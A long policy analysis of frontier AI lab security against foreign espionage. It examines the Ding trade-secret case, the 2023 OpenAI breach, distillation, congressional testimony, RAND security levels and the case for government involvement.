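Prosecutors had charged Ding with economic espionage three months earlier, but none of the opening statements named him. Toner was on OpenAI's board in 2023 when the company told directors about the forum breach, but she didn't cite it either. Several speakers instead cited the suspicion that DeepSeek had copied OpenAI's models through distillation. Toner also cited distillation when she testified again in April 2026, at the same Senate hearing as Lyons, according to CSET (2026). Distillation is an awkward example for an argument about locking down labs, because it doesn't require a break-in.

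Mahmood also proposed a voluntary programme in which the NSA would stage mock attacks on labs to find weaknesses in everything from the storage of weights to the handling of training data. This resembles one item on Aschenbrenner's list, but Mahmood's proposal did not include the merger or the military-style sites. He also wanted a government task force to help companies counter distillation, and legal protection for employees who report security weaknesses.

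Lyons proposed a tax credit for companies' counter-espionage work and federally backed insurance against theft by foreign states, with lower premiums for companies with better security. He argued that executives neglect the problem because the damage from a theft may take years to show up in their accounts.

At a House Intelligence Committee hearing on 21 July 2026, several former officials asked for more help from the intelligence agencies. Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) quotes Frank Cilluffo, a homeland security official under George W. Bush, who said that China's main intelligence service would now be "looking at frontier model companies". H.R. McMaster, national security adviser in Donald Trump's first term, said that counterintelligence had fallen far behind the threat. The former officials wanted agencies that have traditionally guarded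 the government's secrets to protect private companies too. That would be a considerable change in the purpose of counterintelligence, but it would not by itself give the government control of a lab.

### Checks on employees

Aschenbrenner, Toner and Lyons wanted more vetting of staff, but to very different degrees. Toner suggested that Congress make it legally easier for labs to vet and monitor their employees, which would leave the decision to each company.

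Lyons wanted technology companies to have federal authority to check employees for foreign ownership, control or influence, a test the government normally applies to defence contractors. He wanted Congress to override conflicting state laws, such as California's requirement that employers get an applicant's consent and show them the finished report. He also wanted mandatory counterintelligence assessments for every federal contractor and grant recipient, a group far larger than the frontier labs. Aschenbrenner went furthest, calling for government clearances and restrictions on leaving.

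Mahmood described compromised insiders as one of the most serious threats to labs, but did not explicitly ask for vetting. As evidence, he noted that about 38 per cent of the top AI researchers at American institutions took their first degree in China. At a hearing ten weeks later, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the same committee, used the same figure to show how much the United States owes to researchers of Chinese origin. A civil-rights witness at that hearing warned against suspicion based on ancestry.

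### Rules that every lab must follow

Nick Andersen, a former government cybersecurity official, told the May 2025 hearing that the United States did not require companies building advanced models to meet even minimum security standards, and that "this must change". He cited multiple Justice Department indictments as evidence but named none. Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, suggested treating AI companies as critical infrastructure, the category that includes power and water systems. Jensen talked about tax credits and other incentives, and worried that voluntary cooperation could become "voluntold". Andersen agreed with the designation, but saw it as a chance to consider minimum requirements.

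John Villasenor, a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, warned that government oversight could help spies. He criticized a 2023 executive order, since revoked, that would have required some companies to tell the government how they protected their model weights. He argued that hackers would eventually break into the government's database and find a list of targets with a description of each one's defences.

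Mahmood made the most specific demand for compulsory rules. He asked Congress to let the Pentagon set minimum security standards for all large American AI developers. Congress had already told the Pentagon to develop a security framework, but it set no deadline and included only companies that sell to the Pentagon. Mahmood pointed out that some frontier labs no longer sell to it.

His standards could also require labs to report attempted break-ins by hostile states, which neither California nor New York does. Even that requirement might not have covered the 2023 forum breach, because OpenAI believed the hacker was a private individual.

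Shedd's position was less consistent. In his written testimony, he spoke of requiring companies to treat their research and intellectual property as national-security infrastructure. When Representative Johnson raised this at the June hearing and asked what form the requirement would take, Shedd described identifying defence contractors with links to China. For most companies, he preferred education to new legislation. He wanted them to identify their most valuable secrets, reserve strong protection for those, and have security represented among their senior executives.

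### A state-run project, and people who reject one

A few others took up the idea of a national project. *America's Superintelligence Project*, published by the consultancy Gladstone AI in April 2025, says the Chinese Communist Party has "almost certainly" penetrated all the frontier labs. It credits Aschenbrenner's "influential manifesto" with bringing the idea of a Manhattan Project for superintelligence into the mainstream, and warns that such a project would not be easy to set up or secure.

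The belief that China is already inside the labs predates Gladstone's report. Aschenbrenner had quoted the investor Marc Andreessen saying much the same, though Andreessen called it "my own assumption". A year after the report was published, Mahmood cited it as his source for telling Congress that "insiders believe" foreign states regularly steal frontier model weights. No known case involves the theft of a frontier lab's weights, and the claim is far more serious than anything prosecutors alleged against Ding.

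The Gladstone report also lists a formal recommendation from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, among the calls for government involvement in securing AI research. But in the passage Mahmood quotes from its 2024 report, the commission asks for a programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. A government could fund such a programme and still leave security to the companies.

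Some people who accept that the threat is serious still reject a state-run project. Mahmood argued that American AI thrives on private competition, and discussed nationalization mainly as something China might try if it fell further behind. Shedd, who lived in Chile as a child in the early 1970s, told the committee that he did not want to live under "state control of the private sector".

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues against an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. The paper agrees with Aschenbrenner that superintelligence could give one state power over all the others, but argues that China would therefore sabotage the project rather than wait to lose, first with cyberattacks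 and in the last resort by attacking data centres. It still calls for strong protection for model weights, mainly to keep them from terrorists and other rogue actors.

Aschenbrenner had foreseen attacks on data centres too, and treated them as another reason for the government to defend the project. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether a state can protect such a project well enough to finish it, and partly about whether trying to do so would start the conflict that the protection is meant to guard against.

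### What each speaker knew about the Ding case

| Date | Speaker | Case cited | Main demand | Ding's case at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 June 2024 | Aschenbrenner | Ding | A government project with state-grade security | Charged with theft only |
| 7 May 2025 | Toner | None in her opening statement | Voluntary cooperation and easier vetting | Charged with theft and espionage |
| 7 May 2025 | Andersen | Unnamed indictments | Minimum security standards | Charged with theft and espionage |
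| 30 January 2026 | Justice Department and FBI | Ding | Continued enforcement, with companies' help | Convicted on all counts |
| 2 February 2026 | Burnham, for FDD | Ding | More prosecutions and tighter export controls | Convicted on all counts |
| 16 April 2026 | Mahmood | Ding, phishing of OpenAI staff, distillation | Compulsory standards for all large labs | Convicted on all counts |
| 22 April 2026 | Lyons | Ding | New crimes, employee checks and rewards for reporting theft | Convicted on all counts |
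| 25 June 2026 | Shedd | Distillation of Anthropic's models | More prosecutions and education for companies | Convicted on all counts |
| 21 July 2026 | Cilluffo and McMaster | None in press coverage | More counterintelligence for AI companies | Convicted on all counts |

Every statement in the table came before 20 August 2026, when Judge Chhabria acquitted Ding of economic espionage. Burnham and Lyons were right that a jury had convicted Ding of that charge, but quoting them now without mentioning the acquittal would be misleading. Rozhavsky's phrase "on behalf of" and Mahmood's reference to intelligence officers went beyond even the jury's verdict. The Justice Department has appealed and still claims that Ding meant to help the Chinese state.

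## What would it take to protect a lab against a state, and what could only a government do?

The usual measure of AI security is a five-level scale from RAND's 2024 report on model weights. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government specialists and security staff at frontier labs, and listed 38 ways to steal weights. It sorted attackers into five classes by the people, time and money they have, then worked out which defences would probably stop each class.

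### Five kinds of attacker, five levels of defence

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Main defences it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person with some expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Two-step logins, limited access rights, regular software updates |
| 2 | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights kept only on servers and encrypted, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
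| 3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider | Few people with access to weights, software that makes copying them hard, an insider-threat programme, sweeps for hidden devices, two independent layers of defence |
| 4 | A hundred specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with a state's resources | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing, integrity tests for staff, vetting of investors, four independent layers |
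| 5 | A thousand specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, with methods years ahead of public knowledge | A completely isolated network, supervision of everyone with access, protection equal to that for top-secret intelligence, eight independent layers |

Each security level includes the defences of the levels below it. Confidential computing keeps data encrypted while a chip works on it, so someone who controls the rest of the machine still can't read it. RAND wants so many independent layers of defence at the highest level because a state may have a secret way through any one of them.

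The top two classes of attacker both include states. RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can mount more than 100 operations a year of the kind that level four security should stop, but only a handful of the kind that requires level five. A lab at level four would therefore be fairly safe from state hackers unless a government made it one of its few top targets. Aschenbrenner, who argues for military-style sites, assumes that China will make the labs top targets.

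The experts largely agreed about the lower levels but disagreed sharply about the highest. Some thought level three would hold against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation. RAND's definition of level five requires only that a system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most such operations.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues built their parallel scale for algorithmic secrets, and its top level restricts researchers' lives much more. It bans remote work on the most sensitive secrets, includes living quarters on site, and bars anyone from working in more than one of the most sensitive research areas. The last rule is awkward because progress in the field often comes from combining ideas.

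### Can a company reach the top level alone?

In 2024, RAND thought nobody could protect a lab against the most capable states. It called level five "currently not possible" and thought that achieving it would probably take help from the national security community. Part of the difficulty was that labs earn money by letting customers reach their models over the internet, and RAND saw no way for off-the-shelf products and standard practices to defend an internet-connected system against a determined, capable state.

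RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) partly revises that answer. It describes a level-five data centre that companies or governments could build today with "proven technologies". The design divides the system into strictly separated parts and uses data diodes, which let data through in only one direction. But such a centre only runs already-trained models. Training and research are harder to isolate because staff constantly change the code.

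*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) also covers training and research. It is an early draft for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that consulted former government officials and security staff from frontier labs. The group wants labs to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to activate level five within six months of deciding to.

Under the draft, a lab would do its most sensitive work on a network with no outside connections. The weights would stay in "weight enclaves", each inside a single building, where only tested and approved code could run. A physical limit on how fast data can leave should keep the weights in even if other defences fail. If the limit were ten kilobytes a second, copying out one terabyte of weights would take more than three years, but a one-kilobyte algorithmic secret would get through in a tenth of a second.

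A government project would face some of the same obstacles as a company. Today's AI chips fall short of the draft's requirements, and chipmakers need years to design better protection into new ones. Nobody can reliably detect training data that a skilled attacker has poisoned. Vetting is the obstacle that a government could most clearly remove. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private background checks are good enough, but leave open whether labs will need the state's help.

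Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach the top security level. Official standards lag behind this goal. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, which draws on 21 experts, found no security standard specifically for AI data centres. FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* found that existing standards rarely require enough protection against electronic eavesdropping outside classified settings.

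The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has begun work on this. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) reports that NIST's first draft analyses threats and gaps and proposes basic recommendations. NIST (2026) also scheduled workshop talks for July on a RAND standard for level three and the task force's work on level five.

### What the labs promise

Outsiders don't know how secure the labs are. A leader of the SL5 Task Force said in a May 2025 talk, *Security*, that the labs' current security levels were "not publicly stated anywhere". The labs do publish promises about how well they will protect a model once it becomes dangerous enough.

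Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was the clearest about which attackers it covered. The security standard that Anthropic first applied in May 2025, with Claude Opus 4, covered criminal hackers, terrorist groups, corporate spies and ordinary employees. It excluded about ten non-state groups with state-level resources, and states that target Anthropic specifically. About a week before the standard took effect, Anthropic also excluded "sophisticated insiders", meaning staff who have lasting access to systems that handle the weights or who can request more access.

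That version of Anthropic's policy promised protection against states only for future models that could greatly accelerate AI research. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy to separate what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Citing RAND's finding, it gave level five security as an example of something one company might be unable to achieve.

Google DeepMind's 2025 framework uses RAND's security levels. It recommends level two for models that could help people make weapons of mass destruction, level three for models that substantially speed up AI research, and level four for models that can automate it. Even level four does not cover protection against a state's top-priority operations. Level two also does not cover protection against insiders, which RAND calls one of the biggest risks for a system at that level.

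OpenAI's April 2025 framework lists types of control, such as access management and audits, without tying them to a class of attacker. OpenAI said it would halt development of its most dangerous category of model until it had specified adequate protection.

These promises mainly concern model weights. They would have done little for the chip designs and data-centre software that Ding took.

### Which controls would have stopped Ding?

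Google already had several layers of security. It logged file transfers, restricted some floors to certain staff and authenticated every device on its network, according to the Justice Department's indictment. The table lists Ding's actions alongside controls from the scale for algorithmic secrets.

| What Ding did | Control | Level | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened documents on several kinds of hardware | Share documents only with teams that need them | 2 | He could have taken less, though his job required some of them |
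| Pasted text into Apple Notes and made PDFs | Restrict the clipboard and where labelled files can go | 3 | Blocks the trick, or forces him to use a slower one |
| Uploaded files to one personal account for a year | Block suspicious transfers and flag unusual behaviour | 3 | Probably exposes him months earlier |
| Spent five months in China while helping a start-up | Approve travel and require staff to report conflicts of interest | 4 | Prompts questions, which he could answer with lies |
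| Had a colleague scan his badge | Check fingerprints or faces at the door | 4 | Defeats the trick |
| Resigned while keeping the files | Revoke access and confirm deletion | 2 | Comes too late |

Level three would have mattered most. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend an alert when someone repeatedly copies material from several restricted areas to a single destination, which closely matches what Ding did. Google would first have had to divide its documents into restricted areas. It might also have had trouble spotting the uploads because they went to Google's own cloud service, which its engineers use for ordinary work.

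Google had an easier opportunity to catch Ding in December 2023. Dark Reading's *Google Engineer Steals AI Trade Secrets for Chinese Companies* recounts that he gave the company's investigators an innocent explanation for a separate upload. If they had searched his older activity logs that week, they could have found the main theft before he downloaded the secrets to his own computer. This would not have required a new security system or government help.

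Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list the case as an example of the risk from former employees. That is a little misleading, because Ding did all the copying while he still worked at Google, so a better exit interview could not have prevented it.

### The same controls against a recruited insider

Ding copied far more than he could use and then advertised his company on stage. An insider working for a professional intelligence service would probably take a few important facts at a time and keep quiet. Clipboard controls would not stop the insider from memorizing those facts or photographing a screen with a phone. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment at 46 companies in which testers who simply looked around obtained sensitive information in 91 per cent of attempts, and took less than 15 minutes in about half.

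Level-three controls would still force the spy to work slowly. At level four, strict separation between research areas should limit a planted employee to one area. The lab could also give different people slightly different versions of a secret, so that it can trace a leaked copy to its source. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues concede that planted employees would remain hard to detect, and call even level five's stricter vetting an imperfect defence. Aldrich Ames at the CIA and Robert Hanssen at the FBI both held high-level clearances while spying for Moscow.

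Model weights are easier to defend against an insider than the ideas behind them are. A limit on outgoing data works whatever the employee's motives, and requiring two people to approve sensitive operations forces a foreign intelligence service to recruit or deceive a second person. A lab could therefore protect its models quite well and still be poor at protecting its ideas.

### Six forms of government help

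| Government role | What it offers that a company lacks | Legal power needed | Does the lab stay civilian? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Experience of how states attack | None beyond agencies' existing powers | Yes |
| Threat intelligence | Information from spying on the attackers | Existing powers, plus clearances for staff who receive secret warnings | Yes |
| Background checks | Intelligence files and trained investigators | A classified contract or a new law | Yes, but officials can keep people out of sensitive jobs |
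| Binding standards | Rules that also apply to competitors | An act of Congress, or contract terms for government suppliers | Yes, as a regulated company |
| Guarded sites | Federal forces and control of the surrounding area | An agreement to use federal land, or a new law | It can, if the company still runs the work |
| Direct control | Power to classify the research and direct the staff | The owners' consent or an act of Congress, with compensation | No, in the sense that the state decides what it does |

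A government can give a company advice and intelligence and still leave the decisions to the company. Intelligence may be the most useful help against a recruited insider, because a company can watch only its own staff and systems. A counterintelligence agency might intercept messages from the foreign officer who runs the spy, or have a source inside the foreign service. But it might withhold a warning to protect that source.

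Government background checks go further than private ones because investigators can search intelligence files and lying on the federal security clearance form, the SF-86, is a federal crime. The SL5 draft proposes a "Private SF-86" modelled on that form, but employers could check the answers only against sources they may lawfully use. The draft would also require staff in sensitive jobs to report foreign contacts and would limit their outside work. Ding hid his second job from Google, so a form alone might not have revealed it.

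Binding standards would address the problem Aschenbrenner raises, that no lab wants to slow down first. A published standard provides clear requirements, but RAND's study of rules for the nuclear, chemical and health-care industries found that a successful regime also needs capable leadership and institutions, a way to verify compliance and a means of enforcement.

Nuclear power shows how strict such rules can be while companies remain in charge. Private firms own many American reactors, and federal rules require them to screen workers and maintain armed guards. But another federal rule excuses reactor owners from taking specific measures against attacks by an enemy state. Although that rule concerns sabotage rather than spying, it suggests that compulsory level-five security would place an unusually heavy burden on a private company.

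Companies can do much of the construction of guarded sites themselves. The SL5 draft adapts the government's rules for secure intelligence facilities and lets a lab's own security chief approve the result. Companies can also hire armed guards, but they can't legally jam a drone's radio signals or close the airspace above a building. Those powers help against intruders and surveillance but don't stop an employee from sharing secrets from memory.

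Direct control would let officials classify the lab's research. Under the general rules, they may classify information only if the government owns, controls or produced it, or if someone else produced it for the government. They can't simply declare a private lab's methods secret, although a classified contract could cover some of the work. Taking over an unwilling company would be much harder. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills without authority from Congress, even during the Korean War.

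Some institutions fall between a private company and a government agency. The federal government owns Los Alamos National Laboratory, where it develops nuclear weapons, but a contractor runs it and employs most of its staff. An AI lab on this model could keep civilian researchers and managers while the government owned the site and set the goals.

"Civilian" also has a separate meaning in the laws of war. Whether an enemy could lawfully attack a lab depends mainly on whether the site makes an effective contribution to military action and whether destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. Government ownership or soldiers at the gate would not settle the question. A private lab whose models help plan military operations might meet the test, while a state-owned lab that did only medical research probably would not.

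## Do the cases support the argument for government involvement?

The argument for having the government protect frontier labs has four premises:

1. Labs hold secrets whose loss would matter to national security.
2. Foreign states are trying to take those secrets.
3. A company can't stop a state that is determined to take them.
4. A government can, at an acceptable cost.

The argument for Aschenbrenner's government project needs all four premises, but more modest proposals need fewer. For example, a proposal that officials only pass warnings to a lab requires just that the secrets matter and that foreign states want them, because a warning is useful even to a company that can defend itself.

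### Do the labs' secrets matter to national security?

The jury in Ding's case found that Google's documents had economic value, but a secret can be worth a lot of money without mattering to national security. Some stolen secrets clearly do matter to it. Chenguang Gong, an engineer near Los Angeles, took more than 3,600 files from a company that developed technology for detecting nuclear missile launches and helping fighter planes evade heat-seeking missiles, according to the Justice Department. A foreign military could use such files directly, whereas designs for AI chips and data centres would help it only through the models someone later trains on them.

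Nobody is known to have built a working copy of Google's system from Ding's files. His lawyer told the jury that for months Ding "apparently intended to do stuff that he never actually did", according to Bloomberg Government. The judge agreed that he never made a product. On the public evidence, the theft has done no measurable harm to national security.

The best reply is that Ding's failure doesn't show how much the documents were worth. He lacked money and a chip factory, while a large Chinese chipmaker might have used the same files to save years of work. But this is a claim about what another thief could have done, and the designs lose value as Google releases new chips.

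The 2023 OpenAI breach is even weaker evidence, because the public doesn't know what the hacker read. The New York Times article that revealed it, as reprinted in The Star, reported little evidence that AI in 2024 was a significant national security risk. It cited studies by OpenAI, Anthropic and others that found AI was not significantly more dangerous than a search engine.

Models have become far more capable since then, so those studies are now weak evidence against the premise. Susan Rice, a former national security adviser, argued in the same article that officials have a duty to take even unlikely disasters seriously if they would be bad enough. Her argument is reasonable and doesn't depend on what the models of 2024 could do, but it relies on a forecast about AI that neither the Ding case nor the OpenAI hack supports.

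The premise also depends on the lab having a lead, because a rival with equally good methods gains little by stealing the lab's. Clément Delangue, who runs the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, told the Times it was "not crazy" to think that China would soon be ahead. Meta was also giving away its designs at the time, so nobody needed to steal them.

### Are foreign states trying to take them?

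No public case has established that a foreign government ordered a theft from a frontier lab. OpenAI believed its 2023 hacker was acting alone, the 2024 phishing emails had no proven sponsor, and a magistrate judge found insufficient evidence that the engineer accused of bugging OpenAI was spying for Saudi Arabia. In Ding's case, the government proved theft but not a state's involvement, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*.

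Much better evidence comes from outside the AI industry. In January 2025 the United States sanctioned Yin Kecheng, a Shanghai-based hacker involved in a breach of the Treasury's network, according to the Treasury Department's *Treasury Sanctions Company Associated with Salt Typhoon* (2025). The United States also sanctioned a Sichuan company tied to Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group that had broken into American telephone companies. A state that can get into a finance ministry and a phone network has the means to attack an AI lab, and it would be surprising if no state had tried. The premise is therefore very likely true, but the Ding case doesn't make it any more likely.

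A state can also receive secrets from a thief it never recruited. The State Department's *Designation Of Russia-Based Zero-Day Exploits Broker And Affiliates* (2026) describes how Peter Williams stole eight "zero-day exploits", methods of attacking software through flaws that have no patch, from the US defence contractor that employed him. The exploits went to a Russian broker that publicly names the Russian government among its customers. Williams pleaded guilty to ordinary trade-secret theft. A foreign state could therefore benefit even when the thief, like Ding, is convicted of theft but not espionage.

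### What Ding's acquittal means for policy

The threat from China could be real despite the acquittal. The government had to prove beyond reasonable doubt what one man intended or knew when he copied certain files. An intelligence analyst asks what a foreign state is probably doing, and can use intercepted messages and secret informants that prosecutors may be unwilling to reveal in court. Officials don't need near certainty about a threat before they protect something valuable from it.

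A lower standard of proof still requires some evidence. According to MLex, Judge Chhabria saw "no indication at trial" of government ties among Ding's colleagues, which is stronger than saying the evidence fell slightly short. Intelligence agencies may know something that prosecutors didn't show the jury, but Congress and the public can't weigh evidence they haven't seen.

Prosecutors can meet the standard for economic espionage. A jury in Rochester, New York, convicted Ji Wang of two counts of economic espionage and one of attempted economic espionage, according to the Justice Department's *Fiber laser expert convicted by a federal jury of economic espionage*. Officials stressed the military uses of the technology. An appeals court upheld Xiaoqing Zheng's conviction in a case involving GE's turbines.

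Other cases have failed. In February 2026 a jury acquitted John Harold Rogers, a former Federal Reserve adviser, of conspiring to steal confidential information for Chinese intelligence agents, but convicted him of making a false statement to investigators, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Fed Adviser Found Not Guilty of Stealing Data for China* (2026). In July the Justice Department dropped a 15-year-old economic espionage case against Pangang Group, a Chinese state-owned company, according to Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* (2026). The dismissal does not establish that Pangang did nothing wrong, but it suggests that a criminal court may never settle what a foreign state did, even when that state owns the accused company.

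Advocates of counterintelligence help and checks for foreign influence lost their best AI example with the August 2026 acquittal. Those measures make sense only if foreign states are a serious part of the problem. Even if the Justice Department wins its appeal, it will not produce new evidence about China, because the appeals court will work from the same trial record. The acquittal matters less for limiting access to files and watching for unusual transfers, which a lab should do whether a thief wants to serve Beijing or get rich.

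### Spies who are never caught

Advocates can reply that the known cases are a biased sample, since investigators catch careless thieves far more often than professional spies. Some of the best evidence for this comes from the CIA, which had a large collection of its hacking tools stolen in 2016. WikiLeaks published them the next year under the name "Vault 7". An internal CIA report called the theft the largest data loss in the agency's history and said that if a hostile state had taken the tools and kept the theft secret, "we might still be unaware of the loss" (quoted in *Wyden Questions Intelligence Community Cybersecurity Following Damning CIA Report*, from Senator Ron Wyden's office).

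Some invented numbers show how much this could distort the picture. Suppose investigators catch half of all ordinary thieves but only one in twenty state agents, and that they have caught ten thieves and one agent. The likely total for each group is the number caught divided by the share caught:

- Ordinary thieves: 10 ÷ 1/2 = 20
- State agents: 1 ÷ 1/20 = 20

Anyone who read only the court records would think there were ten times as many thieves as agents, when the numbers were equal. But one arrest is a very weak basis for an estimate. Even if the one-in-twenty figure were exactly right, one caught agent would be statistically consistent with a total of anywhere from one to about ninety.

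The sample is also skewed because victims decide what to disclose. OpenAI kept its breach from the public for more than a year and never told the FBI, so there may well be other undisclosed breaches.

Prosecutors' choices could bias the sample in the opposite direction. In February 2023 the Justice and Commerce departments created a Disruptive Technology Strike Force to stop sensitive technology from reaching hostile states (Adams and Brown, 2026, *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage*). Judge Chhabria suspected that prosecutors would not have charged Ding if a country other than China had been involved. An engineer who takes files to a rival in California is more likely to face a civil suit, as in the xAI case. If prosecutors concentrate on suspects with links to China, such links will be more common among criminal cases than among AI thefts in general. Nobody knows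 whether this bias outweighs the bias from spies who escape notice.

### How to keep the claim open to refutation

The same reasoning can make the claim of widespread state theft impossible to refute. The conclusion depends on the share of agents investigators are assumed to catch, and a person can pick a share that gives the answer they want.

| Assumed share of state agents caught | Likely number of agents if investigators catch one | Number that could still be active if they catch none |
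|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 2 | Up to 4 |
| 1 in 20 | 20 | Up to about 60 |
| 1 in 200 | 200 | Up to about 600 |

The last column gives the largest number of agents that would still leave at least a 5 per cent chance of catching nobody. By moving down the table, someone convinced that agents are at work can explain any number of arrests, including none. They can treat an arrest as proof that the agents exist and a lack of arrests as proof of the agents' skill. Claims that China has "almost certainly" penetrated every frontier lab come close to this reasoning when the people making them don't say what they would expect to see if they were wrong.

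To avoid the trap, researchers have to estimate the share of spies who are caught from evidence other than the cases they want to explain. A lab could measure part of this by hiring twenty testers to pose as disloyal employees and try to remove marked files, then counting how many its security staff catch. If they caught eighteen, it would be hard to argue that only one spy in 200 is ever found, while catching only two would make the idea of undetected spies much more credible. The test would probably overstate how many real spies the lab would catch, because a real intelligence service would be more skilled than the testers.

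Stolen secrets can also leave traces where they end up. A lab could plant distinctive but useless methods in its internal documents and watch for them in foreign companies' papers and code. A match would be strong evidence of theft. Years without a match, across many labs and many planted methods, would count against widespread theft, although a careful thief would hide the stolen methods. Chinese models are close behind American ones, but this is poor evidence of theft because distillation, published research and engineers who change jobs can all narrow the gap.

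The most reliable check on the sampling argument comes from the spying country's own communications. In the 1940s American codebreakers began decrypting Soviet intelligence cables, and eventually found references to several hundred people in the United States with covert ties to Moscow. Prosecutors had charged very few of them. The cables were independent evidence that the sampling argument was right about Soviet spies. The US government may have comparable information about China and AI labs. It could publish how many labs it has warned about state-backed intrusions, and how many of those intrusions succeeded, without naming the labs or its sources.

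### Can a company stop a determined state?

Ding's copying method was simple enough that Google could probably have stopped it, or noticed it much sooner, with controls it could run itself. The case therefore seems to support better corporate security, with no obvious role for the government.

GZERO Media's *Oh BTW, OpenAI got hacked and didn’t tell us* reports that after the 2023 breach, some OpenAI employees reasoned that if a private individual could get in, foreign adversaries could too. They were right, because defences that fail against an amateur won't stop a professional. OpenAI's head of security, Matt Knight, told the Times that the company had started investing in security years before it released ChatGPT, so it had not simply ignored the problem.

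But the reply shows only that these companies were insecure at the time, while the premise is that a company can't become secure enough, however hard it tries. A good test would be a lab that lost its secrets to a state after doing everything a private company reasonably could. No such case is on the public record. The only publicly known attempt by a suspected state-linked group to break into a frontier lab was the 2024 phishing campaign, and OpenAI's filters blocked the emails. That isn't very reassuring, because a determined state would try many other methods.

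Microsoft's experience is better evidence for the premise. The company was far larger than any AI start-up and had decades of security experience, yet Chinese hackers used its systems to attack federal networks. The attack also complicates the case for a government takeover, since the hackers reached federal agencies.

For now, the main support for the argument's premise is RAND's 2024 judgement that no lab could yet withstand attacks by the most capable states. No known case confirms this judgement, but it could still be right. Some of RAND's experts doubted that any system could withstand such attacks, so their view is not by itself a reason to make the government responsible for securing the labs.

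### Distillation needs no break-in

Guards and isolated networks can't prevent distillation, whether a lab or the government runs them. The better distillation works, the less a foreign company gains by also stealing the weights, so the less a lab gains by guarding them.

Labs still have good reason to guard model weights, since distillation yields neither the weights nor a lab's methods. A lab may also keep its strongest models to itself for months. During that time a distiller can't collect their answers, so theft is the only way to get the models.

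The distillation campaigns most directly support some kind of government role. Each lab sees only its own customers, while intelligence agencies may be able to identify who is behind a network of false accounts. The White House has committed to sharing intelligence about such campaigns with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to The Next Web. Sharing intelligence doesn't require security clearances for all researchers or a government takeover of the labs.

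### Do governments keep secrets any better?

The Soviet Union had several spies inside the Manhattan Project, the usual model for a state-run AI project. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, passed British security checks before going to work at the guarded laboratory in Los Alamos. In 1945 he gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. The first Soviet atomic bomb, tested four years later, was a close copy.

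More recent failures have involved digital files. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor with a security clearance, copied vast numbers of classified documents from the NSA and gave many of them to journalists. The leak gave other agencies good reason to tighten their controls, but the CIA concluded in its report on Vault 7 that it had "moved too slowly to put in place the safeguards" it knew it needed.

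The CIA unit that built the hacking tools lacked some basic protections. According to FCW's *Lax cybersecurity at CIA unit led to Vault 7 leaks* (2020), employees shared administrator passwords, nothing restricted the use of thumb drives, and the unit had not divided its network to keep different tools apart. The agency didn't know about the theft until WikiLeaks published the documents. Similarly, Google discovered Ding's main theft only after learning that he had pitched his start-up on stage in Beijing.

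The CIA's report blamed priorities as well as technology. The Daily Dot quotes its finding that the unit had focused on "building cyber weapons at the expense of securing their own systems". Aschenbrenner makes much the same complaint about AI labs. A government project racing to build superintelligence before China might also put development ahead of security.

Aschenbrenner expects the labs to resemble defence contractors, but defence contractors have had secrets stolen too. Williams stole from the contractor he worked for between 2022 and 2025, a longer period than the year Ding spent uploading files.

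Defenders of government security can also argue that the known cases are a biased sample. Governments hold enormous numbers of secrets and face the world's best spies, and the public hears about security failures but rarely about foiled plots. A fair test would pit a company and a government agency against the same attacker, which nobody has done. This is a good reason not to treat Fuchs and Snowden as proof that governments protect secrets worse than companies do, but it doesn't show that governments protect them better.

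Governments are better placed than companies to find out who took a secret. Decrypted Soviet cables led investigators to Fuchs, although only after he had done the damage. The Treasury publicly named a hacker in Shanghai within weeks of disclosing the breach of its network. A company can't lawfully intercept a foreign spy agency's messages or recruit a source inside it. The cases therefore support having the government warn labs and investigate thefts more than they support having it take charge of the secrets.

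If the government did take charge of lab security, someone would still have to check its work. After reading the CIA's report, Wyden urged Congress to reconsider intelligence agencies' exemption from federal cybersecurity requirements. Congress had assumed that agencies with so much to protect would exceed those requirements voluntarily.

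## What have labs and governments changed, and did the cases cause it?

Since 2023, frontier labs have closed off parts of their offices, limited who can see sensitive work and hired dozens of people for counterintelligence. The US government has made protecting AI companies an official aim and promised to share intelligence with some of them, but it has mostly asked labs to cooperate and rarely ordered them to. Ding's theft and the 2023 OpenAI breach explain only a small part of these changes.

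A measure that follows a theft may have nothing to do with it. A link is more believable if the people who adopted the measure cited the case when explaining it, although officials and companies also use recent cases to justify decisions they have already made. The best evidence of whether they would have acted anyway is what they were doing before they knew about the cases.

### Precautions older than the cases

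OpenAI's leaders knew about the forum breach by April 2023. Google didn't discover Ding's main theft until that December. The public learned of Ding's case in March 2024 and of the OpenAI breach that July. Several important precautions predate these disclosures.

Since 2018 Google has used an AI system called Facade to search records of employees' activity and document access for suspicious behaviour, according to The Korea Daily's *Silicon Valley* (2026), which summarizes a Wall Street Journal report. Ding began copying four years later, and Google still took 19 months to notice the main theft.

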